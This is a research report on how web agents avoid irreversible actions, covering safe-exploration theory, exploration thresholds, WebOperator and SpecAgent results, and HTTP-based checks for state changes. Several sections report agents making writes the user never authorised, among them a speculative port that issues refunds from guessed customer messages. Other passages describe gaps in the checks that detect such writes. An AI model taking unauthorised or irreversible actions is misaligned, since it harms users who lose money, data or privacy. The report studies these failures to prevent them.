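They prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their practical algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to compute and guarantees safety, but it may miss some safe ways to explore. Labelling tools as reversible or irreversible in general can be harder still. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) study action schemas, which are templates such as "delete file x" that stand for many concrete actions. They find that some questions about the reversibility of schemas are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer them in every case.

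These results concern the general problem, which is far harder than the case of a shop with a visible "Remove" link. They still favour a list of permitted actions over a list of forbidden ones. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (2019) notes that one safe successor is enough to make a state safe, while a state is a dead end only if all its successors are. Similarly, one working route back proves an action reversible, but proving it irreversible requires ruling out every route. An agent can therefore explore the actions it has shown to be reversible and leave out the rest.

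*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an experiment with a rover on cratered terrain. An explorer that didn't check whether it could return soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. The proposed method checked both safety and return, and it covered over 80% of the area it could safely reach. Another safe explorer covered only a small part in the same number of steps, so excluding dangerous actions doesn't by itself make a search thorough.

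### What bans and postponement give up

If an agent executes only actions that leave p unchanged, every state it reaches has the form (p, t). Under a full ban, the agent can still look up a price, but it cannot complete a task that requires a different persistent state, such as a new order in the shop's records. WebChallenger therefore lifts its ban when a task begins.

Postponing irreversible actions makes the task solvable again, but the agent can't compare two of them by trying both, because it can't return to the same state after executing one. It has to choose between them by predicting their outcomes, and those predictions can omit the risk that matters.

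Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, explain how this happens in planners for simulated robots. Suppose a direct path across ice takes 10 steps, but the robot falls through half the time and loses the whole 50-step episode. The expected time is 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 50 = 30 steps, so a 20-step detour is better. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of crossing and falling, a state that matches neither, so the planner doesn't account for the fall and chooses the path across the ice.

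Scoring by distance to the goal adds a second error. Suppose that d measures the time between two states and is the same in both directions. A fall from state z to state z′ takes one step, so the triangle inequality gives

d(z′, goal) ≤ d(z′, z) + d(z, goal) ≤ 1 + d(z, goal)

By this measure, falling through the ice adds at most one step. Chowdhury and colleagues instead learn a distance that can be short in one direction and long in the other, and they average the time to the goal over eight sampled futures. Their planner had the highest average success rate across nine simulated tasks with irreversible outcomes.

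A language model that predicts the next web page doesn't average pages in this way, so the first error doesn't carry over directly. The second error is more relevant, because WebOperator's checklist score rewards progress towards the goal but has no term for the loss if an order turns out to be wrong.

A better prediction can't supply a fact the agent has no access to. Sometimes a quick check can reveal it. In another example by Chowdhury and colleagues, one of two doors is locked, and guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is open adds two steps but brings the total down to 12. On a website, though, the fact may appear only after the agent writes to the site.

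Suppose a second shop sells kettle C for €20 but shows the delivery price only after registration, and that €3 and €12 are equally likely. Without registering, the agent expects to pay €27.50 for C, so it chooses B for €27. If it registers first, it buys C for €23 half the time and B for €27 otherwise, an average of €25. Registering therefore saves €2 on average. But it also gives the shop the user's email address, which the agent can't take back, and whether €2 is enough to justify that depends on the user.

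### An illustrative threshold for exploring an action

A simple calculation, constructed for this report, illustrates how sure an agent should be before it explores an action. Let q be the probability that the action is irreversible, w the probability that it is wrong for the task, L the loss if both are true, and C the loss from postponing a reversible action.

Exploring now costs q · w · L on average. Postponing costs (1 − q) · C, since a delay matters only if the action was reversible after all. Exploring is cheaper if

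q · w · L < (1 − q) · C, which means q < C/(C + wL)

With C = 1, w = 0.3 and L = 200, the threshold is 1/61, or about 1.6%. An agent that is 95% sure an action is reversible should therefore postpone it.

In a tree search, w is often higher than 0.3. If only one of five candidates is right, w averages 0.8 and the threshold falls to 0.6%. The formula also assumes that a correct irreversible action does no harm, which is true only if the search stops afterwards and doesn't place a second order.

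The loss L is the hardest number to estimate. The threshold approaches zero as L grows, falling from 14% at L = 20 to below 0.2% at L = 2,000. Fareed's rule, which bars irreversible steps from early execution whatever their expected value, is equivalent to a threshold of zero. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) examines the case in which a single action can cause an arbitrarily large loss. It notes that standard performance guarantees assume bounded losses and, where actions change the state, either regular resets or a route from every state to every other. Its algorithm learns cautiously without assuming a bound on the loss.

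Postponing a truly irreversible action can also cause a loss, since the last kettle may sell out while the agent compares prices. If such a delay causes a loss of D, the threshold becomes C/(C + wL − D). With D = 30, the threshold roughly doubles to 3.2%. At D = 60, the expected loss from waiting equals that from acting wrongly, so postponement no longer has an advantage under the formula.

An agent also has to estimate q. Without other evidence, it would need to observe about 180 uses of a type of button, none of them irreversible, to be 95% confident that q is below 1.6%. Fareed's system learns from past outcomes how often its guesses succeed, but an agent that learned q by trial on live websites would have to make the mistakes it is supposed to avoid.

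### How branching multiplies the risk

The threshold applies to one action, while a search may try dozens. Suppose a detector misses 5% of irreversible actions, and the search generates 20 irreversible candidates and would execute any that the detector passes. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

To keep this probability at 5%, the detector could miss only about 0.26% of irreversible actions.

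Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the same button can appear on every page and the detector can miss it every time. If misses are perfectly correlated, the probability of any miss is only 5%, but when one occurs, the detector misses all 20. The expected number of misses is one either way, but correlation makes misses less likely to occur at all and more numerous when they do, which matters if each miss places another order.

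A threshold for single actions can't control the total risk of a search. If a search explores 100 actions that each have a 1.6% chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one is irreversible is about 80%. The search may still be worthwhile on average, but a user who wants a low chance of any accident needs a limit for the whole search, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's definition.

### How much of a task the agent can undo

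*Revisable by Design* proposes a measure that is available before the agent begins. Zhai and colleagues define the reversibility ratio of a task as the share of its tools that either leave the world unchanged or have an exact inverse, as opposed to compensable and irreversible ones:

ρ(T) = (unchanging tools + reversible tools)/(all tools available for T)

If each of the eight steps in the kettle purchase were a separate tool, six would count toward ρ, making it 0.75. The other two, applying a single-use voucher and placing the order, are irreversible, and the agent can't complete the task without placing the order. When ρ is high, the agent can explore much of the task but may still need irreversible actions to finish it.

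Zhai and colleagues use the ratio to study users who change their minds while an agent is working. Under their "irreversibility cost principle", if a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instruction. The principle follows almost directly from the definitions, but it identifies limits that a better planner can't remove. The same limits apply to a search that abandons a branch.

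They also conclude that, on average, at least (1 − ρ) · n actions in a run of n have unavoidable costs. That doesn't follow without an assumption about how often the agent uses each tool. With one tool for reading and one for sending, ρ is 0.5, but an agent that reads nine times and sends once incurs such a cost in only one of its ten actions.

The benchmark, StreamBench, has three simulated tasks (planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report), each with ratios from 1.0 down to 0.25. Right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the user gives an instruction that contradicts it. The proposed method goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action, compensates where possible and keeps all earlier work. Across all the methods compared, there were 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3. The proposed method averaged 3.07 out of 5 for quality and wasted 0.78 steps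 per run, while starting over averaged 3.17 and wasted 11.41.

The method's quality fell from 3.70 at a ratio of 1.0 to 3.06 at 0.75, then changed little, with 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25. At the lowest ratio, an agent that simply continued with the new instruction also scored 2.92. The results support a difference between tasks the agent can fully undo and other tasks, but not a steady decline in quality as the ratio falls. The tools were simulated and their classes were labelled in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could calculate the ratio for an unfamiliar website.

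### When reading removes an option

Both the ratio and most exclusion rules treat reading as safe. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models detect when it is unsafe. In its 60 small story worlds, an agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Under one rule, reading only provides information, while under the other, whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading a record can block the change the agent needs to make.

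In one story, a dance takes place only if a dragon head was loaded onto a van and the dancers go to the right gate. There is a 70% chance that the head was left behind, but the agent can go back and load it. A notice names the gate, and a photo taken after the van left shows whether the head is still in the hall. An agent that reads only the notice always succeeds. Looking at the photo first lowers the chance of success to 30%, because the agent can no longer load the head if the photo shows it in the hall.

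Thirty worlds contain such a trap. In another 15, the agent must read a certain record to act optimally, and in the last 15, reading a record blocks a change but is still worthwhile. Each model played every world 12 times under each condition tested. The table gives percentages for the 30 trap worlds under the second rule, where optimal play succeeded in 91% of episodes. The reminder was a one-sentence warning that reading can make some changes impossible.

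| Model | Trap read, no reminder | Trap read, reminder once | Trap read, reminder on every record | Success, no reminder | Success, reminder on every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 91 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39 | 27 | 6 | 76 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | 27 | 1 | 67 | 91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72 | 71 | 70 | 45 | 47 |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet mostly understood the rule, but they didn't apply it before reading a trap. After reading one, they almost always gave up the blocked change or said it would fail. A reminder on every record worked about as well as notes listing what each record would block, so these models could work out the consequences once reminded.

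Banning all reads would be a poor remedy. Zhang calculated that in the trap worlds the best policy succeeds 90% of the time, an agent that never reads 66%, and an agent that reads the trap first and then plays optimally 41%. In the worlds where a record is essential, never reading lowers the success rate from 96% to 50%.

The worlds are artificial, and the rates depend on the wording. When Zhang rephrased the rule, Sonnet read the trap in 77% of episodes instead of 56%. He wrote the worlds with help from a Claude model, which then checked them, and no human has validated them yet. The study therefore gives little evidence of how often reading causes trouble on real websites, but the problem exists outside these worlds. Opening a message can send a read receipt, and visiting a single-use link uses it up. An allowlist that admits every read would let a search open that link on a branch it later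 abandons.

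## Benchmark experiments on task success

The formal arguments do not establish how often an irreversible action keeps an agent from finishing its task. If such actions are rare, or a wrong one seldom spoils the result, excluding them may do little for the success rate. Most of the experimental evidence comes from WebOperator, which postpones state-changing actions, and SpecAgent, which holds them for review. Neither system was tested in a way that isolates the effect of exclusion.

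### WebOperator's scores on WebArena

Dihan and colleagues ran WebOperator on all 812 WebArena tasks, with GPT-4o proposing and scoring the actions. It completed 24.4% of the tasks with a budget of five steps per task, 42.7% with ten, 48.4% with 15 and 54.6% with 20. Part of this rise is unrelated to search, because an agent limited to five steps can't finish a task that needs eight.

The 2024 tree search by Koh and colleagues had scored 19.2% with GPT-4o, and WebPilot, the best later tree search with that model, had scored 37.2%. Dihan and colleagues attribute WebOperator's higher score to their search design. That claim is too strong, because they took the other scores from the original papers and WebOperator also gets help unrelated to its search. At each step, it looks up similar steps in a database of past runs, which an earlier project had collected by exploring the same websites. ScribeAgent,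 which combines GPT-4o with a model trained on web workflows, scored 53.0% without tree search.

WebOperator's score with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, is no longer near the top, ranking 13th of 52 systems on Steel.dev's public leaderboard in late November 2026. WebTactix, another tree search, led with 74.3%, or 594 of the 799 tasks it counted. WebChallenger, which bans flagged clicks while it maps a site, scored 56.3%, slightly more than WebOperator, using an open model with 32 billion parameters. The ten highest entries all date from February 2026 or earlier, so the leaderboard probably understates what the newest models can do. On the newer *WebArena-Pro*, two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, are tied for first.

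Dihan and colleagues also tested WebOperator on 129 tasks on live websites, where it scored 63.57%, against 48.84% for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. But this test shows little about irreversible actions, because 83 of the tasks were on Wolfram Alpha, Hugging Face, arXiv and Google Search, where users mostly look things up.

### What each component added

The more useful experiment is an ablation, in which Dihan and colleagues built up the agent one step at a time and tested each version on 155 WebArena tasks. They started with a simple agent that proposes one action per page, which solved 74 tasks. Rejecting invalid actions, proposing several candidates, merging duplicates and varying the prompt raised this to 85. They added tree search only after these changes. The table shows the last five versions, with percentages converted into numbers of tasks.

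| Version | All (155) | Success rate | Forum (19) | Code hosting (30) | Shop (45) | Store admin (35) | Map (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several candidates, no tree search | 85 | 54.84% | 12 | 20 | 24 | 13 | 16 |
| + plain tree search | 80 | 51.61% | 8 | 20 | 23 | 13 | 16 |
| + handling of state-changing actions, and checkpoints | 80 | 51.61% | 12 | 20 | 23 | 13 | 12 |
| + selection rule | 91 | 58.71% | 13 | 21 | 26 | 16 | 15 |
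| + verified backtracking | 93 | 60.00% | 15 | 21 | 24 | 18 | 15 |

With plain tree search, the agent solved five fewer tasks, four of them on the forum. The next version re-roots the search after actions it recognises as state-changing and returns to earlier pages through checkpoints. It solved as many tasks in total as plain tree search, with four more on the forum and four fewer on the map.

The forum result fits what we would expect if exclusion works. Forum tasks often involve posting something, so a search that ignores state changes can easily do damage there. The map result needs another explanation, because the map is a read-only site with no data to protect. The system may have misclassified harmless clicks as state-changing and discarded its search tree, or the checkpoints may have returned the agent to the wrong view. The difference of four tasks may also be due to chance, since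 the model chose its actions with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7). Dihan and colleagues added both components at once, so it is also unclear which one produced the gain on the forum.

The selection rule brought the largest improvement, 11 tasks. It orders candidates partly by type, so it is the component that postpones state-changing actions, but it also postpones terminating actions. Dihan and colleagues list stopping too early or with the wrong answer among the main causes of failure, so the rule may help mainly by making the agent explore for longer. Three of the 11 tasks were on the read-only map, where postponing state changes can't have helped.

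The order in which the components were added also matters. The selection rule was added to a system that could already recognise state changes, and it might have helped less without that ability. Recognising state changes may likewise help little until the search uses that information to choose its next action. Testing all four combinations of the two components would settle this. A simpler test would be to run the finished system with every action treated as safe.

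With tree search, including the handling of state changes, the agent completed 93 tasks, eight more than the 85 completed by the best version without it. The improvements made before tree search had added 11 tasks. So on this benchmark, better candidate actions helped at least as much as being able to backtrack.

### How far to trust a difference of a few tasks

Each task accounts for 0.65 percentage points, so the last step in the table, from 58.71% to 60.00%, is a difference of two tasks. The agent solved two more tasks on the forum and two more in store administration, but two fewer in the shop. A second run could well reverse this overall gain.

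In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT 5.5 on a 165-task version of the benchmark and reviewed the failed runs by hand. In each of four settings, they found 9 to 14 runs that had completed the task but that the automatic evaluator had marked as failures, often because of the answer's format. Counting these runs as successes would raise the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, about as much as the selection rule added to WebOperator. A comparison between two versions of an agent is reliable only if such errors affect both versions equally.

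The agent also attempted the same tasks with and without a written guide to the usual route through each site. With 25 steps, it solved 20 tasks only with the guide and 14 only without it. The net gain of six tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

Dihan and colleagues publish totals but not which tasks were gained or lost with the selection rule. The totals fit 22 tasks gained and 11 lost, which would mean the rule changed outcomes about as often as the guide did, but they also fit 12 gained and one lost. If the rule made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time in the first case and less than 1% of the time in the second.

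Scores from different set-ups are even harder to compare. In the audit, GPT 5.5 passed the automatic evaluator on 26% to 31% of tasks, while Dihan and colleagues' simplest agent passed 48% of their 155 tasks using the much older GPT-4o. How an agent reads pages and submits answers can evidently matter more than which model it uses.

### SpecAgent: holding writes without losing tasks

The main experiments in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* used Qwen3.5-4B as SpecAgent's small drafting model and Qwen3.5-397B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters, as its large reviewing model. Much of the testing used τ²-Bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer and can look up and change records. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, and each system attempted every task three times.

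| Benchmark | Small model alone | SpecAgent | Large model alone | SpecAgent's time relative to large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 41% |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 80.4% | 87.7% | 88.6% | 54% |
| VitaBench, food delivery | 34.0% | 44.5% | 48.0% | 69% |
| AutomationBench, business workflows | 6.8% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 57% |

On τ²-Bench, SpecAgent matched the large model or came within a point of it, in about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to +5.3 points for airline tasks and from −4.7 to +2.9 for retail, so a loss of several points is still possible. SpecAgent also used more computation, about 30% more on airline tasks and 38% more on retail.

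The results were weaker where the small model was further behind the large one. On AutomationBench, SpecAgent closed only 44% of the gap between the two. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark with real tool servers, it scored 59.4%, 67.3% and 74.3% with three large models, which scored 72.3%, 76.2% and 84.2% alone. SpecAgent wasn't faster there, because the small model ran on a single local graphics card.

These experiments show that an agent can hold every write for review and still complete about as many customer-service tasks as a large model that holds nothing, but they don't show that holding the writes causes the improvement over the small model. SpecAgent also differs from the small model alone in that a large model checks the steps leading up to each write and replaces those it rejects. The ablations tested other choices, such as holding replies as well. None let the writes run first and had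 the large model review them afterwards, which would have measured the effect of the delay itself.

### A port that let speculated writes run

In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) use a fast model to guess what will happen next. Like Fareed, they restrict early execution, allowing it only when the effects are idempotent, reversible or confined to a sandbox. They count a refund or replacement as a way to repair a wrong guess, so "reversible" includes compensation. On retail tasks, the fast model guessed 22% to 38% of tool calls correctly, but they did not measure how many tasks the agent completed.

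SpecAgent's developers adapted the released code to τ²-Bench as a baseline. Here, the large model makes every official decision. Whenever it replies to the customer, the small model guesses the customer's next message, and the large model makes up to five tool calls in advance based on that guess. When the real message arrives, the system adds the results of those calls to the conversation.

The calls run on the live database, as in the released code. No filter restricts them to reads, and the system never compares the guess with what the customer wrote. Suppose the agent asks a customer whether she wants a refund or an exchange. If the small model guesses "refund", the agent can issue the refund while she is still typing "exchange".

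This port completed 72.0% of airline tasks and 48.5% of retail tasks. The large model alone completed 86.0% and 88.6%, and even the small model alone did better than the port, at 80.0% and 80.4%. Adding speculation to the large model thus lowered its success rate by 14 percentage points on airline tasks and about 40 on retail tasks.

The appendix gives two possible causes for this drop. The early calls, made before the agent knows what the user wants, may change the database, and they add results to the conversation that are based on a message nobody sent. The appendix says these causes "plausibly" explain part of the drop, and SpecAgent's developers did not investigate further. The second cause would apply even if every early call were a read, because the large model might mistake the guessed request for a real one.

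Wrong guesses were probably common, since well over half of the guessed calls in Ye and colleagues' retail test were wrong, though that test used different models. Running the port again with only reads allowed would show how much of the loss comes from writes. Until then, the result is good evidence against speculating without safeguards, but only suggestive evidence about irreversible actions. It doesn't count against the method as designed, because the port lacked the protection Ye and colleagues call for.

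### What success rates leave out

A success rate can also miss the damage that exclusion is meant to prevent. If an agent orders both kettles during its search and the benchmark checks only for an order of kettle B, the run counts as a success.

Some benchmarks pass runs that make unwanted changes. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), a run succeeds if the agent's changes to the database include all the required ones, whatever else it changed. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in its own tests, where an agent that creates a second, unwanted record still passes. Its developers therefore checked the write requests in more than 5,800 runs and found few that the task had not asked for. But their tasks were short and involved only one platform, and they expect side effects to matter more on harder tasks.

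Several benchmarks from 2026 check for unwanted changes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the database before and after a run and scores the run zero if anything changed that the task didn't call for. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final records in 507 business cases with a correct version, which detects duplicates and changes to unrelated records. Each task in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) lists what the agent must change and what it must leave alone. For example, if the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, an agent that also marks another message fails.

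AutomationBench also checks that certain unwanted changes are absent. SpecAgent closed a smaller share of the gap on AutomationBench than on any other benchmark in the SpecAgent table. Side effects may not be the reason, since the large model alone solved only 15.2% of the benchmark's tasks.

The most detailed figures come from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark lists the writes the user has authorised, and a program checks every write the agent makes against that list. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs but made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2%. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included such a write.

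Many of the unauthorised writes in successful runs come from tasks with an ambiguous request, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails match. The agent is supposed to ask which one the user means, and any write before that counts as a violation. Without these tasks, the share of successful runs with an unauthorised write falls to 4.1%, which is a fairer estimate of what an ordinary success rate would miss.

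Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised writes. GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised writes in 7.5% and DeepSeek in 23.9%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the difference between success and unauthorised writes is more informative than the rates themselves. An unauthorised write isn't necessarily irreversible, but in 7.6% of all runs the write was visible to someone outside the organisation, such as the recipient of an email, and these writes are the hardest for an agent to undo.

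The models in this test worked along a single path. A tree search would also make writes on branches it later abandons, and how a benchmark counts those writes would affect which search scores best. Suppose an agent puts a kettle in the basket to see the delivery charge, then takes it out again. A benchmark that checks every write could count both steps as violations, while one that compares only the state before and after would count neither. The before-and-after comparison is better suited to testing the exclusion of irreversible actions, because it penalises an agent only for what it failed to undo. However, it misses effects outside the recorded data, such as a customer reading a message before the agent deletes it.

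Success rates also count all failures the same, whether the agent gives up without changing anything or leaves a half-finished record behind. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for older desktop software, distinguishes four outcomes instead of two because failed runs can leave lasting changes in files and records.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) comes closest to measuring irreversibility itself. Its main outcome is whether data the agent wrongly deleted or altered are still lost after a recovery drill with the database's own tools. It separately records the damage before recovery and the agent's destructive commands that failed. It therefore counts deleting a table with a working backup as damage but not as permanent loss.

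## Detecting state changes from web requests and page elements

Benchmark developers control the site's database, so they can compare its records before and after a run. An agent on a live shop has no such access and must judge whether each action changes the site's state, preferably before taking it. The agent can easily collect evidence from the page element it is about to use and from the requests the browser sends when it uses that element. WebOperator relies on both, but both depend on conventions that websites don't always follow.

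### HTTP methods and the meaning of "safe"

Browsers communicate with websites by sending HTTP requests and receiving responses. Every request has a method and an address, and some carry data in a body. When a customer opens a product page, the browser sends a GET request. When the customer submits an order form, the browser usually sends a POST request with the form entries in the body. Modern sites also use PUT to replace a record, PATCH to change part of one and DELETE to remove one.

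The current internet standard *HTTP Semantics* (IETF, 2022) calls a request method safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the browser neither requests nor expects a change on the server. It lists four safe methods: GET, HEAD (a GET that returns no page content), OPTIONS (which asks how a client can communicate with the server) and TRACE (a test that echoes the request). POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE are not safe.

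This definition covers what the browser requests, but a server may do more. Most servers log every request, and a click on an advertisement can charge the advertiser. The IETF still considers such requests safe, because the user did not ask for the extra effect and can't be held accountable for it. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't help an agent that needs to return to an earlier state. An agent that follows the standard can still cancel a subscription by sending a GET request.

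Site owners are responsible for keeping GET requests harmless. Some sites put the action in the address, as in "page?do=delete". The HTTP standard requires the owner to disable such an action for safe methods like GET, because programs that fetch every link on a page, such as one Google released in 2005, would otherwise trigger it.

### The Google Web Accelerator

Google launched a test version of its Web Accelerator on 4 May 2005. The program sped up browsing partly by prefetching, or loading the pages behind links before the user clicks them. Two days later, *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) reported that a few customers of the software company 37signals had complained about deleted accounts. The company found that the accelerator had followed links that deleted data, and blocked it within 30 minutes.

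Gruber (2005) quoted Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, as saying that the accelerator had ignored the dialogs that asked users to confirm deletions. The page shows such a dialog when someone clicks the link, so a program that requests the address directly never triggers it. A search that opens stored addresses instead of clicking links can bypass the same protection.

Google had tried to avoid such links by making the accelerator skip any with a question mark in the address. Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web, and her colleagues expected links that perform functions such as deletion to contain one. This rule would have caught "page?do=delete" but missed "/items/12/delete". Mayer conceded to Hicks that the assumption might be wrong. Fried conceded that a deletion technically belongs behind a button but pointed out that many sites deviate from the standards.

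Under the standard of the time, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything other than retrieve data, and Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, noted that this wording allows exceptions for valid reasons. The current standard uses "MUST" for the site owner's duty, but stricter wording doesn't fix existing sites. A searching agent faces much the same risk as the accelerator, since it follows links on unfamiliar sites while logged in as the user.

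### QUERY, a safe method with a body

The convention also causes false alarms, because many sites send harmless searches by POST. With GET, the whole search has to fit in the address, which is awkward for long or complex searches, and addresses are more likely than request bodies to end up in logs. POST avoids both problems by putting the search in the body. However, *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) explains that one can't tell such a POST only reads data without knowing the particular server.

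The RFC Editor's *RFC 10008 on The HTTP QUERY Method* (2026) defines a new method, QUERY, which carries a body like POST but is safe and idempotent like GET. It was published as a Proposed Standard in June 2026. According to InfoQ (2026), QUERY is the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010.

QUERY could reduce false alarms. If a shop sent its product search by QUERY, an agent could recognise the request as read-only from the method alone. It doesn't reduce misses, because a site that wrongly deletes records by GET will continue to do so. Each site also has to adopt QUERY, and after six months it is safe to assume that agents will still encounter many searches sent by POST.

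### WebOperator's check before execution

Dihan and colleagues designed WebOperator's first check to be fast. It considers only the type of action and the page element, and it runs before the browser does anything, so the search can still postpone the action. It applies these rules in order:

1. If the user is not logged in, every action is safe.
2. A click on anything other than a button is safe.
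3. A click on a button is safe if the label suggests navigation or a passing effect, such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export". It is also safe if the button is disabled or opens a pop-up.
4. Any other click on a button is potentially state-changing.
5. Filling in a field and pressing Enter is potentially state-changing.
6. Everything else, such as scrolling or opening an address, is safe.

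Under the fourth rule, WebOperator flags any button whose label it doesn't recognise as harmless, including one labelled "Let's go". This caution helps catch ordinary buttons with unusual labels, which WebChallenger's filter can miss because it looks for submit buttons and risky words.

The second rule depends on the convention Fried described, that links navigate and buttons act. Dihan and colleagues themselves give logging out as an example of a destructive action, but many sites offer it as a link, which this rule treats as safe. One early user of the Web Accelerator told Hicks that every click in his web mail led back to the sign-in page, apparently because the program kept following the sign-out link. If WebOperator made the same mistake, the agent would be logged out, and the first rule would then treat every further action as safe.

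The first rule presumably exists because on many sites only logged-in users can change records. A shop with guest checkout is an exception. Once a guest has entered an address and a card number, clicking "Place order" charges the card, but the check would let the search explore that click like any other.

The rules also classify the same search differently depending on how the agent submits it. If the agent types "kettle" and clicks "Search", the rules treat the action as safe. If it presses Enter instead, they flag the action, although both usually send the same request. The rules always treat ticking a box as safe, although some sites save a setting as soon as the user ticks the box.

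These rules do not use confirmation dialogs, even though WebOperator includes them, along with other pop-ups, in the page description that the language model receives. A dialog reading "Are you sure you want to delete this?" is strong evidence of a state change because the site's own developers wrote it. It also usually appears before the browser sends the request, when the agent can still cancel. Many irreversible actions have no such dialog, so checking for one could only supplement the other rules.

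### The check after execution

The second check monitors the network requests that an action triggers while the browser carries it out. If they are all GET requests, the action normally counts as safe. A POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request counts as a strong sign that the action changed persistent state, and the search then re-roots.

This check can stop the search from returning to out-of-date pages, but it can't prevent irreversible actions. It detects an order from the order request itself, and by the time the system has registered that request, the shop has too. Dihan and colleagues call the check "definitive", which is too strong because it relies on site owners to use HTTP methods correctly.

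The list of four methods is also incomplete. The registry kept by IANA, which administers the internet's technical names and numbers, contains other unsafe methods, including COPY, MOVE and MKCALENDAR, which some file and calendar servers accept. Most shops don't use them, but a check that treated every method as state-changing unless the registry marked it as safe would cover them without extra work and would also classify QUERY correctly.

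It is unclear whether the second check also covers actions that the first one passed. If it does, it can detect a link that sends a POST request, and the search can at least discard its outdated branches. If it covers only flagged actions, the request goes undetected and the search continues with a tree that no longer matches the site.

WebOperator also sends some requests before either check runs. When the language model proposes opening an address, the system tests whether the address is valid by loading it in a new tab with the user's login, then closes the tab. This prefetching has the same weakness as Google's accelerator. If the address is an unsubscribe link or a single-use link, the test unsubscribes the user or uses up the link, even if the search never selects the action.

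### What the 37% figure measures

Dihan and colleagues report that the second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged. They conclude that the first check is useful but not very precise, and explain that a better one would need more computation.

The 37% figure is the share of flagged actions that the second check confirms. It would equal the first check's precision, the share of flagged actions that change state, only if the second check were always right. Suppose the first check flags 100 actions and the second confirms 37. If ten of the 37 were searches sent by POST that changed no state, and five of the other 63 changed state through GET requests, the true precision would be 32%. Other errors could push it above 37%. The second check also could not have confirmed flagged actions that the search postponed and never executed, and it isn't clear whether the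 unconfirmed 63% includes them.

Low precision can be acceptable. With the losses assumed in the illustrative threshold above, an agent should postpone any action with more than a 1.6% chance of being irreversible. Even if only one in ten of the confirmed actions were irreversible, a flagged action would have a 3.7% chance of being irreversible, so the agent should still postpone it.

The miss rate matters more, but Dihan and colleagues don't report it. Suppose the same agent also took 900 actions that the first check didn't flag, and that the 37 confirmed actions were the only real state changes among the flagged ones. If three of the 900 changed state, the check would have missed three of 40 state changes, or 7.5%. If 37 of them did, it would have missed half. The agreement figure would be 37% in both cases.

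The comparison leaves out the read-only map site, where false alarms would have been easiest to count because any flag there is a false alarm.

### Seven actions under the two checks

The table shows the results of both checks for seven actions by a logged-in user, assuming the second check runs after every action and counts all requests, including those to other companies' servers. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that the browser and server can exchange messages without a new HTTP request each time.

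| Action | First check | Second check | What really happens | Consequence for the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Search", which sends a POST | Safe | State-changing | The site only reads data | Discards its tree for nothing |
| Open a product link, which also sends an analytics POST | Safe | State-changing | A log entry that doesn't affect the task | Discards its tree for nothing, perhaps on every page |
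| Click "Add to basket" (POST) | Flagged | State-changing | A reversible state change | Postpones the action, then re-roots |
| Click "Place order" (POST) | Flagged | State-changing | An irreversible purchase | Postpones the order, but can't stop it once selected |
| Click an unsubscribe link (GET) | Safe | Safe | The subscription ends, irreversibly if the agent can't renew it | May unsubscribe the user on a branch it later abandons |
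| Click "Send" in a support chat (WebSocket) | Flagged | Safe | An irreversible message | Postpones it, but then keeps the old tree and may send another |
| Tick "Compare", which saves a list in local storage | Safe | Safe | A reversible state change | Keeps branches whose pages may now look different |

Analytics requests could do the most harm to the search, because a site can send one after every click. Many sites send them with a browser function called sendBeacon, which uses POST. If the system treated them as state changes, it would re-root after almost every step on a live shop and could hardly compare branches. WebArena's self-hosted sites are a poor test of this problem, since they don't have a commercial shop's advertising and tracking. Ignoring requests to other companies' servers would remove many of these false alarms, but could also hide a payment made through an outside provider.

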